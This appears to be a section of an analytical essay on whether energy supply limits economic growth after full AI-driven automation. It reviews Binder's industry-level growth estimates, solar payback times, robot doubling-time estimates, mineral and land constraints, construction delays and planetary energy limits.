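Even abundant energy may not make people much richer. In the growing cases, output per person grows at the rate of energy per person multiplied by

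energy's elasticity / (energy's elasticity + labour's elasticity)

With typical cost shares of 0.05 for energy and 0.70 for labour, 15 percent annual growth in energy per person raises output per person by only 1 percent a year. With the elasticities that Kümmel and Lindenberger fitted for Germany, 0.47 for energy and 0.15 for labour, the increase is about 11 percent a year. The dispute over energy's importance therefore matters here too, but in the opposite direction, because an economy gains more from making energy abundant if energy is more important.

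The multiplier is low in the first case because Lemoine's robots make only panels and other robots, and people still do all the work in the rest of the economy. The model shows how energy could stop being a bottleneck, but it doesn't describe full automation.

The December 2025 draft also doesn't establish that real solar panels are productive enough. Its numerical part is unfinished, with missing charts and unwritten results. According to one sentence in that part, both oil and solar power meet the condition for energy-fuelled growth, but the draft's own theory rules this out for oil.

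### Binder's calculation for a fully automated economy

In the AK model, machines do all the work, and growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, works out how fast real industries could grow this way. That rate depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can reproduce themselves.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate that speed. For example, an economy might make a single product, with each dollar of annual output using up 50 cents of materials and requiring a dollar's worth of equipment, of which 8 cents' worth wears out each year. That leaves 42 cents to invest in new equipment, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.42 a year and double in about 20 months.

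Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes this check for 398 US industries at once. It combines the government's 2017 input-output tables with data on each industry's buildings and equipment. It assumes that AI and robots replace every worker, at a cost of $30,000 per robot body plus the data centres to control them, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The results below also assume that factories run around the clock and that people reinvest everything.

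| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil-based, as today | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| The same, with oil and gas five times as costly in equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |

These rates also compound continuously, so a rate of 0.45 a year means growth of 57 percent over a year. Four hours of storage wouldn't last a night, so an economy running only on solar power would need more batteries or would have to stop many factories after dark. Either would slow growth further.

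In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, up from 1 percent today, and construction 20 percent, up from 5 percent. Robots would be only about 1 percent, so their price matters less than one might expect. If robots and the computing they need cost ten times as much, growth with fossil fuels would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year.

The result isn't specific to American industry. With coarser data and free labour, the rate is 0.54 a year for the United States and between 0.39 and 0.68 for 15 other rich countries, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 a year by assuming that industry does without offices, builds less durable machines and returns to older methods. For example, a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per tonne,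 which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. These gains are plausible, but several rest on rough guesses about how far industries could change.

### Solar power as the slowest part

Binder also calculated payback times for individual industries, counting what each one needs from its whole supply chain. The payback time is about 18 days for steel, 29 days for machine tools, and 30 days for electricity from today's power stations, but 1.6 years for electricity from solar farms. A solar farm needs no fuel, so nearly all its cost comes before it produces anything.

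By the payback rule, an all-solar economy can't grow faster than 1/1.6, or about 0.64 a year, however little everything else takes to produce. The whole economy grows at 0.48 a year in this version of the model, so solar power is the tightest constraint. In the version with today's energy sources, making energy free raises growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit.

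Today's panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them partly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubles every few months would have little use for that durability, so Binder sketched a panel that needs to last only one year. The panel is a thin plastic film with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystalline material. Robots would unroll it across the ground and staple it down. Batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron would supply power at night.

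With a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would repay the energy used to make its materials in about ten days. If that were the only energy it had to repay, it could double in a week. But building the smelters and factories also takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy they are always too new to have spread that energy over much output. Including it lengthens the doubling time to 13 days. Construction and processing delays lengthen it to 16 days, and slow transport between factories could lengthen it to about a month.

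This calculation is about what physics might allow, and it gives no reason to expect such growth soon. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency, but nobody makes them on a large scale. Researchers have tested a crucial battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to work for a year. The estimate also covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains, which Binder thinks could limit growth more.

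### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates a similar starting speed using simpler methods. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first, which they guess could raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories would come next, followed eventually by molecular-scale machines.

They estimate the robots' doubling time in two ways. US manufacturers add about half as much value each year as their physical capital is worth, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years, or one if AI ran factories much better. The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen that to one to two years, and cheap AI planning could reduce it to about one year.

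Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so the agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at one point they put the initial doubling time at a few years.

*The Industrial Explosion* predicts that the doubling time for automated industry will shorten as robots get cheaper, perhaps to days or weeks. Its evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but animals feed on plants that have already collected solar energy, while robots would have to build their own power supply. A commenter on the LessWrong version made a related objection, that the energy needed to make solar panels sets a longer minimum doubling time. The commenter is right about today's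 technology. An energy payback time of 1.6 years for solar panels rules out doubling in less than about 13 months, so doubling in weeks depends on something like Binder's lightweight panels.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that the earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots. They assume that each uses 100 watts, like a human body, and that robots get 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth. The robots would need 10,000 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), but covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would supply only about 6,000. Binder's robots also use about 1,000 watts each, which would lower the number of robots at least tenfold. That still leaves trillions of robots, so the overestimate matters little for the early years of a boom.

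### Automation, minerals and land

All these calculations assume robots that can do any job in mining, construction and manufacturing. Binder argues that the hard part is controlling them. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery, so an AI as capable as their human operators could do the same work. This is a good reason to expect such robots soon after sufficiently capable AI, but it doesn't establish when that AI will arrive or how reliably it will work in conditions such as those in a muddy quarry.

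Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That works if they can learn the remaining jobs and live near them. Chip factories could also be a bottleneck. They account for little of the capital in Binder's model, but they are unusually complex and slow to expand.

Vasco Grilo thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is (note on Moorhouse 2026, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder). This criticism is fair, and Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

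Minerals look like a minor constraint. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper again, about 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that each tonne of copper would then need 1.4 times as much mining equipment. In an economy ten times larger, it would need 3.3 times as much, though the ore might be so poor that the estimate no longer holds. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the annual growth rate by only about 0.02 in total.

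Oil is scarcer and would run short somewhere between a doubling and a quadrupling of the capital stock. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate, so the growth rates for solar and nuclear power are more relevant than the 0.79 for fossil fuels. The light solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, five times the world's present energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

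Politics would probably limit the land available for solar panels before physical space ran out. At a sunny site, a 25 percent efficient panel delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying ten times today's energy use would take 5 million square kilometres of panels, about half the area of the United States or 3 percent of the world's land. Real solar farms would need more land because they leave gaps between rows. But a unit of solar electricity does more useful work than a unit of energy from coal or oil, so the economy would need fewer units.

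### Delays, consumption and consent

Equipment adds nothing to output until it is finished. If capital would grow at a rate r without delays, and each new machine or building takes t years to come into use, growth falls to the value of g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gt)

The reason is that the capital starting work today comes from the output of t years ago, when the economy was smaller. The table applies this to Binder's solar economy, where r is 0.45 if people reinvest everything. The figures are rough because they use the same delay for all capital.

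| Average delay | Growth per year, everything reinvested | Growth per year, half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 25% |
| 6 months | 45% | 23% |
| 1 year | 38% | 21% |
| 2 years | 30% | 18% |
| 5 years | 20% | 13% |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its full industry model on the fastest construction times on record and removes all time spent on regulation. It also leaves out order backlogs, on the grounds that a backlog reflects a queue of customers and doesn't make a turbine slower to build. That is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for years, but not for the first few years, because builders would start with the present waits for grid connections, turbines and transformers. With five-year delays and half of output consumed, the solar economy would grow by 13 percent a year, slightly less than the 14.3 percent growth in energy supply that a tenfold economy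 would need.

How much people would reinvest is hard to predict. Binder thinks reinvesting half is a cautious assumption, since companies and countries that consumed more would fall behind their rivals. Rivalry on that scale has usually involved war or preparation for war, so Binder's argument makes fast growth more plausible but also less desirable.

Governments or voters might also refuse to allow this expansion. Binder answers that any state or country that permitted the robots would become far richer than its neighbours, and that "someone would say yes". But the first robot factories would need chips and machine tools from abroad, which would give a few governments some power to delay them. Binder's article mentions that the United States temporarily restricted exports of the AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release. Such controls might delay a boom by years, though keeping them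 in place everywhere for decades would be much harder.

### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates above are for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy has many restaurants and offices but few factories that make machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition industry by industry, starting from the moment of full automation and keeping consumption from falling below today's level.

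Metals and machinery double within months because they start so small. Energy takes longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. It can't double in the first two years even if people reinvest everything. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With 30 percent reinvested and a delay of one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

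If each later doubling also took 2.3 years, energy supply would reach ten times its present level a little under ten years after full automation. For physical output to grow tenfold within 15 years, full automation would therefore have to arrive within about five, unless earlier stages of automation had already caused a large boom. This calculation assumes the current mix of fuels, and switching to solar power would take longer. For such forecasts, the date when robots can do nearly all physical work matters more than whether energy supply could then double every year or every two years.

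Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. As Trammell's examples show, statisticians might record much slower GDP growth if prices of manufactured goods collapsed, but the boom would need just as much energy.

### How many doublings the earth allows

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate when growing energy use would reach various physical limits. Energy use growing at a rate r reaches M times its present level after ln(M)/r years, or ln(M)/0.69 doublings. For fuels, they add up consumption over the whole period. The table uses their starting point of 633 exajoules a year, about 20 TW. The figures for panels on land, the 1 percent waste-heat limit and fuels without deuterium are calculated from their numbers and those above.

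| Limit | Energy use when reached, as a multiple of today's | Doublings | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on 5% of land | 15 | 3.9 | 18 |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the earth absorbs | 60 | 5.9 | 27 |
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium run out | 150 | 7.3 | 34 |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 | 8.2 | 38 |
| All sunlight reaching the earth | 8,600 | 13 | 60 |
| Waste heat makes the oceans boil | 22,000 | 14 | 67 |
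| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 3.7 billion | 32 | 147 |
| The sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 44 | 204 |

Deuterium, a form of hydrogen, could fuel fusion reactors. The deuterium in the oceans contains more than 20 million times as much energy as all the other fuels combined, but that would allow only about 24 more doublings of energy use. An economy that fused it on Earth would overheat the planet long before using it up.

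The waste-heat limits apply mainly to fuels, fusion and power sent down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Heat would become a serious problem well before the oceans boiled. An extra 1 percent of absorbed energy would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C, before counting effects such as additional water vapour in the air.

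The years in the table aren't forecasts. Nachtrieb and Smith base their 15 percent growth rate on the recent growth of data centres, which use a tiny share of the world's energy, and the simplest version of their calculation applies that rate to all energy use. They acknowledge that higher energy prices or more efficient chips could slow the growth of AI long before it reached these limits.

The number of doublings doesn't depend on that rate. If energy use stays in fixed proportion to output, a tenfold rise in output would take about three doublings of energy use, which is within every limit in the table. A second tenfold rise would bring the total to between six and seven doublings, and solar panels would have to cover about a third of the world's land.
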